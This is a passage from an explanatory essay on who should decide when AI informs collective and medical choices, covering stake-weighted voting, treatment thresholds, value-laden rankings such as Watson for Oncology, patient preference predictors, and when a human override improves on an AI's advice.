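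Equal votes are then a special case, suited to national elections, in which citizens have roughly similar stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when stakes are plainly unequal, equal votes are disrespectful, because people who care little about the result can impose it on people who have much to lose.

Suppose six patients share a dialysis unit, and its scheduling software proposes new appointment times. Five patients would have a slightly easier journey, a gain of 1 each. The sixth would lose his job, a loss of 10.

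| Voting rule | For the plan | Against the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 5 | 1 | The plan passes |
| Stake-weighted votes | 5 | 10 | The plan fails |

The plan would leave the group worse off by 5 in total, and only the weighted vote rejects it. To see why, let u(x) be how well a person fares under option x. In a choice between x and y, she votes for the option under which she fares better, and her vote's weight is the size of the difference between u(x) and u(y). The total weight for x minus the total weight for y is then the sum of u(x) − u(y) over everyone, so x wins exactly when the group's total is higher under x.

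Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version that can give priority to people who are badly off. Before taking the differences, they apply a concave function (one that rises ever more slowly), such as the square root, to each person's level of interests. If a plan lowers a well-off person from 100 to 81, the square root falls from 10 to 9, so her stake is 1. If it also raises a badly off person from 1 to 9, the square root rises from 1 to 3, so his stake is 2. The plan passes by 2 to 1, but it would fail by 19 to 8 if votes were weighted by the raw differences.

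Weighted votes also prevent a well-known defect of majority rule. In this example, three patients choose when a clinic should open, and the numbers measure how well each option suits each patient.

| Patient | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With equal votes, the group goes round in a circle, because the morning beats the afternoon, the afternoon beats the evening, and the evening beats the morning, each by 2 to 1. With stake-weighted votes, the morning beats the afternoon by 10 to 3 and the evening by 10 to 2, and the afternoon beats the evening by 3 to 2. A circle cannot occur with these weights, because the option with the higher total stake always wins, and the totals are 11 for the morning, 4 for the afternoon and 3 for the evening. But Ana's weight has to change with each pair of options. She has 10 votes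 between morning and evening but only 1 between afternoon and evening.

A person's power over the result can differ from her share of the votes. The dialysis patient with 10 of the 15 votes decides alone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the reverse case, in which one voter has a single vote and three others have two each. Any two of those three form a majority, so the single vote never matters. They treat proportionality as a guideline and note that the gap between votes and power is small in large electorates. The gap can be very large in a committee of five or six.

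They reject giving experts extra votes unless everyone has the same interests, which is also the condition for weighting votes by accuracy. Experts should instead influence decisions through other people's votes, by giving reasons that those people accept after thinking them over. Influence through charisma, threats or manipulation has no such justification. By this test, an AI has the right kind of influence if it explains to the six patients why the old timetable causes delays, but not if its messages exploit their fear of missing treatment.

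### Where the weights come from

The dialysis result depends on the assumption that the patients have comparable stakes, report them honestly, and vote according to their interests.

Comparing stakes means deciding how many easier journeys matter as much as one job. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think only a general theory of justice can supply such comparisons. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice, and that building a voting system on one theory settles that disagreement before anyone votes. In the example with square roots, the choice between raw numbers and square roots decided whether the plan passed.

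Another of their objections is less convincing. They say that the proposal gives two equally well-off people equal weight even if a decision transforms one person's life and barely affects the other's. But the formula in the theorem uses the difference between the options, so someone the decision barely affects has little weight. She could outweigh a person with far more to gain or lose only if she were worse off and the formula gave her a great deal of priority.

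A more practical difficulty is that people can exaggerate their stakes. If each of the five patients claims a gain of 3 instead of 1, the plan passes by 15 to 10. Somebody else therefore has to set or check the weights. This is sometimes feasible, because outsiders can often see roughly how much a person has at stake without knowing which option she prefers. For example, they can tell from a map that a nuclear plant matters more to people who live nearby, but they need a vote to find out whether those people want the jobs more than they fear an accident.

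Another possible remedy is a rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca, which Angell and Huseby discuss. Everyone would have the same total voting power and could divide it among the decisions that affect them. The proposal is meant to promote equality, but it would also discourage exaggeration, since a patient who used most of his votes on appointment times would have few left for anything else. The drawback is that someone affected by many decisions would have less say over each of them. Angell and Huseby would instead set the weights for each decision separately.

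They admit that separate weights may sometimes give a rich person with many investments more influence than a poor person. But they deny that more money always means a stronger interest. A billionaire's loss on one investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a place its way of life depends on, particularly if autonomy matters more to those who have little of it.

Finally, people may vote against their own interests by mistake. Angell and Huseby imagine a badly off voter whose vote gets extra weight, which he uses to elect a candidate whose policies make him poorer. His vote then gets even more weight, and he re-elects her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recommend well-designed discussion to correct factual mistakes. An accurate AI could help with that, provided people could question it.

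### The suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave a counterexample to the idea that people have a right to a say in whatever importantly affects their lives. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

Arrhenius replies that Nozick reads the principle too narrowly. Having a say need not mean having a vote, and people can have different degrees and kinds of influence. The woman can have a veto because marriage is such a vital interest of hers. The men may still present their case and send her flowers and poems, and she may ignore them or tell them to stop.

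This reply saves the principle only by giving self-determination a special status. Suppose the woman's stake is 10 and each of the four men's is 3. If the men agreed on which of them should marry her, they would outvote her by 12 to 10. To prevent this, the principle has to include a rule that other people's interests, however large, cannot outweigh her control over her own marriage. Arrhenius accepts this and says that a person may even be a dictator over some decisions, such as those that concern her human rights. He also denies that someone disgusted by a neighbour's reading or sex life should have any power over it, however distressed he is.

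Brighouse and Fleurbaey try to derive such rights from proportionality itself. They argue that human rights usually protect matters in which only one person has a stake, such as her thoughts and her bodily integrity. This argument works for thoughts but not for the suitors or the brother who needs a kidney, because other people have a stake in those choices. A group should therefore ask whether a decision belongs to one person before it weighs anyone's votes. Goodin (2011) reaches a related conclusion from within democratic theory in *Democratically Binding*. He argues that an ideal world need not limit who may vote, but should still limit what they may vote on.

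### Who counts as affected

A more technical objection is that the all-affected principle is circular. The political theorist David Miller imagines a group X that must choose between two policies, one that would harm another group, Y, and one that would leave Y as it is. It seems we cannot know whether Y should take part until we know which policy is chosen.

Arrhenius measures a group's stake by the difference between the options, not by the change from how things are now. Suppose Policy 1 gives group X a value of 10 and group Y a value of −10, while Policy 2 gives them 5 and 0. The choice makes a difference of 5 to X and 10 to Y, so both groups have a stake whichever policy is chosen, and Y's is twice as large.

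Miller's other worry is that nearly any decision could affect nearly anyone. Goodin accepted this consequence in his influential 2007 article, *Enfranchising All-Affected Interests*. According to Fung and Gray, he argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that possibly affects them. Arrhenius would either include only people whose interests are actually at stake or scale people's influence by their probability of being affected, so that someone with a one in a million chance of being harmed would have almost no say.

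How much a person has at stake in a decision also depends on which options are considered. If a benefits agency considers only two versions of a risk score, and both flag a family for investigation, the family has no stake in the choice between them. It would have a large stake if the agency also considered not using a score. Whoever chooses the options therefore partly determines who counts as affected, which is a good reason to let people comment on the options before they are final.

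The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a different problem. If the affected people should decide, somebody must first decide who they are. That decision should presumably be democratic too, which requires an earlier vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that who is affected is something to find out, not to vote on, just as utilitarians do not use a calculation of happiness to decide what happiness is. This ends the regress in theory, but in practice whoever estimates the effects has considerable power. If an AI estimates them, affected people need some way to challenge its estimates.

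### Being affected and being ruled

A rival theory, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote only to people whom a law or rule binds. The reasoning is that governments claim a special power to command and punish, so their subjects are entitled to a share of that power. A country's tax binds its residents but merely affects a foreign exporter who loses sales because of it. The theory would exclude the Danes from decisions about Barsebäck.

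The principle that people subject to a law should have a vote on it appears to include fewer people than the all-affected principle, but Arrhenius doubts that it does. Swedish law requires him to wear a seat belt in a car even if he never travels by car, because he could be prosecuted if he travelled without one. In the same sense, South African law binds people who have never been to South Africa, because they could be prosecuted if they went there and broke it. He suggests treating subjection to law as one way a decision can affect someone, not as a separate basis for a vote.

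That loses a useful distinction between being ordered to do something and suffering a side effect, since an order needs its own justification. But the all-subjected principle is of little use when power is private. A bank that uses an AI to refuse loans does not order applicants to do anything, although they may lose a home if they are refused. Fung and Gray point out that many theorists now apply the all-affected principle to companies and charities as well as governments.

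Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that customers of a private company have a form of power because they can leave, and that this works well enough in large, anonymous markets. It works badly when leaving is difficult or when a decision has to take account of a person's particular circumstances. An applicant can try another bank, but this helps little if every bank uses the same model, and a family on benefits has no other agency to go to.

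### People who cannot speak for themselves

Some affected people cannot take part in a decision. An unconscious patient has as much at stake in her treatment as any other patient, and young children will spend years in the school system. Brighouse and Fleurbaey base their proposal on the principle that everyone, including such people, should have their interests effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. People should represent themselves whenever possible. When they cannot do so adequately, a trustee should take over the rest of their share of the decision, and the best trustee is whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests.

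Different decisions may call for different trustees. Parents are usually good judges of a child's short-term interests, but the authors see no reason to give them extra votes in elections, where the whole electorate can represent children. They also want competence tests to be publicly defensible. An age limit for voting is crude, but it humiliates nobody because it applies to everyone in turn. Ranking adults by their moral competence would be humiliating, so all adults above a threshold should count as equally competent.

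*Defining the demos* (2012) argues against basing votes on interests. Democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everything that has interests is an agent. A newborn baby, for example, has interests but cannot make a political choice. Its parents can protect it, but it's hard to see how the baby would be governing itself through them. On this view, limiting what voters may do to others matters more than extending the vote.

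Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that distant generations pose no problem for the all-affected principle because we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now. That is hard to believe when the decision is about nuclear waste. A familiar argument for such a view is that large policies change which people are born, so those who live with the waste would not otherwise have existed and cannot be worse off because of it. Even if this argument is sound, many people will conclude that we should care about more than making particular people worse off.

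### To count, to be heard and to decide

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three different claims that affected people can make. The weakest is that whoever decides must count their interests. A stronger claim is that the decider must hear their case and consider it before choosing. The strongest is that they should decide, alone or through a share of the votes. Fung and Gray draw similar distinctions between a vote, standing to speak, and a duty on decision makers to review the effects of what they do.

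A person can have one of these without the others. The designers of a risk score might carefully weigh the harm of wrongly refusing benefits without speaking to a claimant. An agency might hold a hearing and then ignore everything people said.

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Self-determination | Deciding alone, but only about one's own life |
| Autonomy as a basis for the all-affected principle | A share in collective decisions |
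| The stake-weighting theorem | Counting everyone's interests; votes only as a means to this |
| The all-subjected principle | A share in the decision, for those whom a rule binds |
| Nozick's suitors | No right to decide; the suitors' interests may still count |
| Trusteeship | Counting the interests of people who cannot take part |

The theorem shows that weighted votes pick the option with the highest total, but it doesn't show that a vote is necessary, since anyone who knew all the stakes and preferences could find that option by adding them up. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that a vote is still necessary because we may know how much people have at stake without knowing what they want. A program that could predict what everyone wanted would remove this reason for voting, but not their other reasons, which are that people have an interest in running their own lives and in having others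 recognise them as able to do so. Using a perfect prediction of the six dialysis patients' votes would take their interests into account without letting them decide.

The woman with the nodule has reason to count her husband's interests and to hear what he thinks, but he cannot consent to the biopsy for her. The family on benefits cannot expect to rule on its own claim, because taxpayers and other claimants have a stake in how the agency spends its money. But it can expect the caseworker to hear its side before she acts on the risk score, and as citizens its adult members can claim a share in deciding whether the agency should use a score at all.

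## Dividing a decision into questions of fact and questions of value

A common compromise is for experts to estimate what will happen under each option, and for the people affected to say how much each outcome matters to them. A lung specialist or an AI system may be able to estimate the chance that a nodule is cancer, but the patient knows best how hard three months of worry would be for her. If this works, neither side has to overrule the other, because they answer different questions.

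### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced a formula for combining the answers to the questions of fact and value. It gives the lowest chance of disease at which a treatment is worth having.

Let p be the chance that a patient has the disease. Let B be the benefit of treatment if she has it, and H the harm of treatment if she doesn't. Both compare treatment with no treatment, in the same units. With probability p she gains B, and with probability 1 − p she loses H, so treatment is better on average if

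pB > (1 − p)H

Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, which means that she should have the treatment if

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold.

Suppose the AI estimates that two patients each have a 15 percent chance of cancer, and the treatment is an operation to remove the nodule. Both patients count the harm of a needless operation as 1. One has young children and wants to live as long as possible, so she counts the benefit of removing a cancer as 9. The other cares more about staying well this year and counts the same benefit as 3.

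| | H | B | Threshold | Average benefit at 15% | Average harm at 15% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with young children | 1 | 9 | 10% | 1.35 | 0.85 | Operate |
| Patient who wants a good year | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.85 | Don't operate |

The AI's estimate is the same for both women, yet one should have the operation and the other should not.

The patients don't need to put separate numbers on H and B, because only the ratio matters. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats three instructions as equivalent: act when the probability is above 33 percent, count a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and take a bet at odds of 2 to 1. A doctor could ask a patient how many needless operations she would accept to catch one cancer. The mother would say nine, and the other patient would say three.

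The formula can also be used to work out the value judgment behind a threshold. If a hospital recommends a biopsy when the risk of cancer reaches 10 percent, it is treating a biopsy that finds cancer as nine times as good as a needless biopsy is bad. At 20 percent, the ratio is four. Whoever chose the threshold made that judgment for every patient, perhaps without noticing.

The 58-year-old woman's doctor estimated 30 percent and her AI estimated 12, and the formula shows when this disagreement matters. If her threshold for a biopsy is 8 percent, both estimates favour having one, and if it is 40 percent, both favour waiting. She needs to know who is right only if her threshold lies between 12 and 30 percent. So it may be sensible to ask her what she cares about before anyone argues over the scan.

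*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) later extended the formula to treatments that sometimes fail. In the simplest case, where a failed operation is as bad as a needless one, the patient divides her threshold by the chance of success. If the operation works 60 percent of the time, the mother's threshold rises from 10 to 16.7 percent, so at 15 percent she should no longer have it.

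Doctors can also test before they treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two risk thresholds. A patient whose risk is below the lower one should have neither the test nor the treatment. If her risk is above the higher one, she should have the treatment without the test, and if it is in between, she should have the test and act on the result. Suppose a PET/CT scan detects 90 percent of cancers and clears 80 percent of harmless nodules, and its cost, radiation and delay are a tenth as bad as a needless operation. The mother should then have the scan if her risk is between 4 and 41 percent, and the other patient should have it if hers is between 10 and 64 percent. At 15 percent, both should have it, because a positive result raises the chance of cancer to 44 percent, above both women's treatment thresholds, and a negative result lowers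 it to 2 percent, below both. With a good enough test, the two women would make the same choices even though they value the outcomes differently.

The formula doesn't completely separate facts from values, because H and B each contain both. The benefit of removing a cancer depends partly on how many years the operation is likely to add, which the surgeon knows better than the patient, and partly on what the patient wants those years for. Someone has to describe the outcomes to the patient before she can say how much they matter.

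### Rankings that the patient never chose

A system that recommends treatments relies on a judgment about how much each outcome matters. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined Watson for Oncology, a program that IBM developed with oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Watson classed treatments as recommended, worth considering or advised against, and ranked them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without their cancer returning. A patient who preferred a few good months at home to a longer period of chemotherapy might have found her choice near the bottom of the list.

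McDougall objected that the system ranked options by a general goal, longer life, which the patient had not chosen. It also did not encourage doctors and patients to see that values were involved, so they might think the computer had simply found the right answer. She thought it was not enough to let the patient react to the finished list, because the patient's values should drive the ranking from the start. She proposed "value-flexible" AI, which would rank the options according to each patient's goals. She thought this could improve on current practice, since many doctors rarely ask about those goals.

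The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall with three objections in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* One was that Watson was machine learning and not AI, which makes little difference because McDougall's complaint is about the ranking. Another was that machine learning is better placed than overworked oncologists to take account of patients' differing values. That may be true, but it is a reason to build the kind of system McDougall wants.

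His most serious objection was that Watson gave advice and did not make decisions. He argued that respect for autonomy requires patients to take part in the decision, but not in producing the evidence for it. He added that doctors have always been able to sway patients by the way they present the options, so the problem predates computers.

This would be a good answer if Watson had reported only evidence, such as each treatment's survival rates and side effects, but it also sorted treatments into green, amber and red, which requires assuming a goal. Di Nucci is more persuasive when he warns that advice which includes the patient's preferences might become opaque and no longer purely medical. A patient who sees one tailored recommendation can't tell whether surgery came top because it works best or because of a box she ticked on a form. A program could avoid this by showing its estimates of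 each treatment's effects separately from the weight it gives to her preferences.

McDougall replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that she saw opportunities as well as risks in such systems. Di Nucci later became more cautious. In *Ethics of medical AI*, he, Jensen and Tupasela accept that supporting a decision and making it lie on a continuum, because Watson supported oncologists partly by producing its own list of recommendations.

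They also question the evidence for Watson's quality, which was largely its agreement with oncologists. In an Indian study, Watson agreed with the experts in 96.4 percent of lung cancer cases and 81 percent of colon cancer cases. In a Thai study, overall agreement was 83 percent. Both studies counted a match if the experts' choice was anywhere in the green or amber group. The Thai researchers attributed some of the disagreements to local oncologists' preference for guidelines from outside the United States. These figures cannot resolve McDougall's objection, because if the oncologists and the program both aim for the longest survival, they will agree with each other even when the patient does not share that aim.

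Telling patients what a system aims for would help, but *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) argues that it would not be enough. In its example, Alice wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter born, so her doctor, Bob, favours chemotherapy. An AI that aims to maximise years of life recommends palliative care. Bob might ignore this recommendation because it seems not to suit Alice's goal. But the AI may have estimated that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth, in which case she would suffer the side effects for nothing. Bob needs the reasons for the recommendation to tell whether it conflicts with her goal.

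Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a way to test the dispute by experiment. Researchers who study patient decision aids, such as leaflets that compare treatments, already measure "value-congruence", or how well patients' choices fit their values. They could compare patients whose doctors use an AI with those whose doctors do not. If the first group more often chose treatments that conflicted with what they said they cared about, McDougall's worry would have some empirical support.

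Newer systems may give written advice instead of a ranked list. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School argues in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) that values enter medical AI when people give feedback that teaches a system how to respond. That feedback can favour physicians, hospital administrators or insurers. A patient is even less likely to spot the goal behind a fluent paragraph of advice than the goal behind a ranking by survival.

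### How much evidence is enough

McDougall objected to a recommendation, but an older argument in the philosophy of science also applies to the expert's factual claims, which makes it more troubling for the division between facts and values. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug is free of a deadly ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

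Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that it arises well before the final conclusion. One of her examples was a set of rat liver slides that pathologists examined to find out whether dioxin causes cancer. Some slides were hard to classify. Counting the doubtful ones as tumours is more likely to make dioxin look too dangerous, while counting them as healthy is more likely to make it look too safe. The pathologist has to classify every slide, and regulators may never learn how many were doubtful.

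*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to research on AI itself. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict how people's lives would turn out, and their models did poorly. Governments may miss chances to make their policies more effective if we conclude too readily that such outcomes are unpredictable, but they may waste money and harm the people they meant to help if we are too quick to conclude the opposite. Similarly, a statistician can tell an agency how often a risk score for families who claim benefits is wrong, but whether the score is accurate enough to use depends on what the errors do to those families.

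### Choices behind a probability

One reply is that the expert should not draw the conclusion. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should give probabilities and leave others to act on them. In the threshold formula, the AI likewise supplies the probability p, and the patient supplies the rest.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 15 percent has accepted that figure, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. This is correct, but the decision often matters little. Reporting 15 percent when the right figure is 16 will change few patients' decisions, whereas wrongly reporting "no cancer" could lead to a patient's death.

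The choices that developers make before the AI produces a number can matter much more. One is what the AI should predict. Some lung cancers grow so slowly that they would never make the patient ill. An AI that predicts whether a pathologist would find cancer might estimate 15 percent, while one that predicts whether the nodule would ever make the patient ill might estimate 9 percent. Both could be accurate. The mother with a threshold of 10 percent would have the operation on the first estimate and decline it on the second. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports that Passi and Barocas observed data scientists at work and found that choosing what to predict involves judgment and negotiation.

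The choice of target also affects what the patient should count as a benefit. *The threshold model revisited* points out that the classic formula counts outcomes twice if the definition of the disease already includes them. If the AI's 9 percent covers only cancers that would make her ill, she should not reduce B to allow for harmless ones, because the estimate already excludes them.

The training labels, the answers the AI learns from, can raise a similar problem. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of whether patients will recover after a cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support from an unconscious patient, nobody can find out whether she would have woken up. Developers could leave such patients out, count them all as deaths or ask experts to guess. Several labels may be equally justifiable, each relying on assumptions that nobody can confirm or refute. The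 paper concludes that choosing arbitrarily among them may be unethical when the consequences are serious. If developers count the patients as deaths, for instance, the AI may learn to predict poor outcomes for similar patients, and doctors may then withdraw life support from them too.

Past decisions can distort an estimate even when every label is correct. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* cites work by Coston and colleagues on the difference between the risk people faced under earlier decisions and the risk they would face under a different decision. If surgeons operated early on the most suspicious nodules and many of those patients survived, an AI that learned from these outcomes could underestimate the risk of such nodules for a patient who chose to wait.

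A patient can choose her own threshold during a consultation but not the target, because the developers set one target for everybody. She can therefore claim a share in the collective decision about the target, as she can for a hospital's general biopsy threshold. If patients have no such share, the people who supply the facts will already have made several of the value judgments.

### Leaving the threshold open

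Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, apply the reply about probabilities to cancer screening. Many diagnostic systems calculate a probability. Their designers can hide it and recommend further tests whenever it passes a fixed threshold, show it to the doctor and patient, or combine it with information about the patient's values to produce a recommendation specific to her. Birch and colleagues reject the fixed threshold because patients differ in how they feel about false alarms and missed cancers.

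To illustrate a fixed threshold, they imagine software that recalls a patient if her chance of cancer is above 70 percent. By the formula, this would make sense only if an unnecessary recall were more than twice as bad as a necessary one is good. Hardly any patient would agree with that, but a patient who saw only "no recall" could not object to the threshold.

Birch and colleagues suggest learning what patients value through a questionnaire like those financial advisers use to measure how much risk an investor will accept. It might ask whether a patient would rather risk complications from treating a harmless tumour than miss a dangerous one. They acknowledge that the wording may sway the answers, and that many patients have never heard that screening can find cancers that would have done no harm. Someone who usually hates false alarms may also feel differently in a particular case, so she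 must be able to override her earlier answers. Patients who have no preference, or don't want to state one, still need a default threshold, which means someone else weighs the outcomes for them.

A single percentage can also look more precise than it is. If the training data were sparse or unrepresentative, a range would be more accurate, but the mother could not tell from a range of 8 to 25 percent whether her risk is above or below 10 percent.

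Reporting a probability also helps only if the number stays the same when the stakes change. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this on six small language models with 200 cases from fields such as medicine, finance and education. They asked each model for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. Then they gave it the same evidence, told it how serious each of the two possible errors would be, and asked for the probability again and a decision. The added information should have changed only the decision. When the models gave short answers without reasoning, their probabilities moved by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the model had just given.

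Further training reduced the shifts to between 2 and 12 points. In half of the cases, the researchers also withheld how bad one or both kinds of error would be, so that no decision was justified. Before training, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. Afterwards, they did so in 85 to 99.7 percent. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found the most advanced models fairly coherent, so their results apply mostly to small models that a hospital might run on its own computers. But the trained models, unlike Watson, could give a risk and decline to recommend anything until somebody had said how bad the errors would be.

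### Predicting what a patient would want

The division assumes that the affected person is the best source of her own values. AI may eventually challenge that assumption too, perhaps first in the care of patients who can't speak for themselves. Most people leave no written instructions for their care, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) points out that the instructions people do leave often fail to cover the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a relative, who in many countries must follow "substituted judgment" and choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives got this wrong about a third of the time.

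In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would use the answers to estimate the probability that an unconscious patient with similar characteristics would want a treatment. Rid and Wendler believed the evidence suggested it could predict an average person's preferences as accurately as relatives could.

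A method can be accurate on average and still make serious mistakes about unusual patients. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would refuse long-term ventilation and 20 would want it. A predictor that always answers "refuse" is right about 80 patients but wrong about all 20 who want ventilation. Relatives who are right two-thirds of the time in both groups are right about only 67 patients, but these include 13 of the 20. Which method is better depends on whether it is worse to keep someone alive against her wishes or to let someone die who wanted to live, so Rudner's point about weighing errors applies here too.

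Critics also object that a person's treatment should reflect her own values, not those of people who resemble her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection with the P4, a language model that learns from the patient's own data, such as her social media posts. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects this version too. The P4 certainly faces a practical difficulty, because if a patient wrote at length about life support, her family can read it themselves, and if she posted only holiday photographs, the model has little to learn from.

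*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply by the P4's proposers to their published critics, grants that some of the concerns have weight but denies that they are reasons not to develop the P4. It still describes the P4 as something that might be "realized", so any claim that the P4 predicts better than a husband or a doctor remains a forecast. That claim will also be hard to test. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want, hide the answers, and see whether a model or a spouse guesses them more accurately. But healthy people may not know how they would choose when ill, and a patient who never wakes can't confirm whether a prediction was right.

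### Predicting a choice and making it

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that we should therefore do it. Even a perfect predictor would do only part of what a relative does, because it would answer the factual question without supporting the moral claim. A doctor who believes that an unconscious patient should have whatever is best for her could accept the prediction and still choose another treatment.

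In inheritance law, a rough prediction of what people want is useful, but it doesn't count as their choice. If a man dies without a will, the law divides his property among his closest family, partly because most people would want that. Any valid will replaces this default, even one that leaves everything to an animal charity and that no one would have predicted.

How a predictor reaches its answer may matter as well. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that many people they interviewed described deciding by rules with cut-offs, whereas preference models often add up weighted factors. A patient's rule might be "no ventilator for more than two weeks". A model that adds up her age, diagnosis and religion could predict her choice correctly in most cases but get it wrong in the one that arises. In their survey of 150 Americans, 86.6 percent could imagine a situation in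 which they would prefer an AI that reasons as a thoughtful person would to an equally accurate one that does not. That question was easy to say yes to, and when the survey covered 16 specific uses, a clear majority preferred the human-like system in only five, though these included moral dilemmas and the allocation of medical resources.

A conscious patient can form a preference while she is deciding. The woman with the nodule may not know what she wants until she has asked how long the biopsy takes, talked to her husband and slept on it. A prediction might help her think, for example if the doctor tells her that most people with her priorities wait, and if an AI's prediction is uncertain, it can ask her what she wants. If the predictor puts the probability that she will wait at 95 percent and she asks for the biopsy, the prediction was wrong, and the hospital has reason to correct its model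 but not her choice.

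## Whether a human final say makes decisions better

A patient can overrule a prediction of her wishes because the wishes are hers. A doctor who overrules an AI's estimate of her cancer risk can't give that reason, because nobody chooses what the risk is. His final say helps her only if it makes the estimate more accurate.

Researchers use two standards to judge whether a human final say makes decisions better. If a doctor and an AI together do better than the doctor alone, the result is augmentation. If they also do better than the AI alone, it is synergy. Augmentation is a good reason for the doctor to look at the AI's answer, but not yet a reason to let him overrule it, because the AI might have done better still without him.

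### The arithmetic of taking advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives an AI's advice and has the final say. Let p be the person's accuracy without advice and a the AI's accuracy. The formula also needs two rates that describe how the person responds when the AI disagrees:

- HR, the hit rate, is how often the person follows the AI when the AI is right and the person was wrong.
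- FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often the person follows the AI when the AI is wrong and the person was right.

If the human and the AI make their mistakes independently, and the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares, then

accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p)a × HR

Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and an AI 90 percent of the time. In 100 typical cases, their answers combine as follows.

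| Doctor's own answer | AI's answer | Cases | The final answer is right if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | The doctor keeps his answer |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | The doctor rejects the advice |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | The doctor follows the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Never |

The AI alone gets 90 cases right, the 72 and the 18. A doctor with the final say can add up to 8 cases that the AI gets wrong, but he may lose some of the 18. The pair therefore beats the AI only if

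0.08(1 − FAR) > 0.18(1 − HR)

If the doctor follows half of the correct advice that contradicts him, the right-hand side is 0.09. The left-hand side can't exceed 0.08, so even a doctor who caught all the AI's mistakes would get worse results than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, he must accept more than 56 percent of such advice, or more than 64 percent if he misses a fifth of the AI's mistakes.

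Augmentation is much easier to achieve. With a hit rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, the doctor's accuracy rises from 80 to 87.4 percent. He has good reason to be pleased with the AI, but his patients would have done better if he had always agreed with it.

The more accurate the AI is, the more of its correct advice the doctor has to accept to do better than the AI alone. If the AI were only as accurate as the doctor, he would improve on it by following correct advice more often than incorrect advice. If it were right 95 percent of the time, he would have to accept more than 79 percent of the correct advice that contradicted him, even if he never accepted incorrect advice. If it were right 99 percent of the time, he would have to accept more than 96 percent.

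People rarely come close to these rates. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. In the example above, a doctor with these rates would be right in 84.5 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for the AI.

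Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people being poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take either. A doctor could overcome this reluctance by accepting everything the AI recommends, which would bring him up to 90 percent, but then his final say would add nothing.

### When overrides help

The formula assumes that the human and the AI err independently. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, drop that assumption and derive two conditions for synergy. The first, Human Correction, holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the human against it. The second, Algorithmic Correction, holds if the human is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the AI instead. If the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree, synergy occurs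 exactly when both conditions hold.

If the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction is enough by itself. The pair's results differ from the AI's only where the human overrides it. An override adds a correct answer if it fixes a mistake and loses one if the AI was right. So a doctor improves on a more accurate AI if and only if more than half of his overrides are right. A hospital could check this if it recorded both the doctor's own answer and the AI's, and later learned the correct answer.

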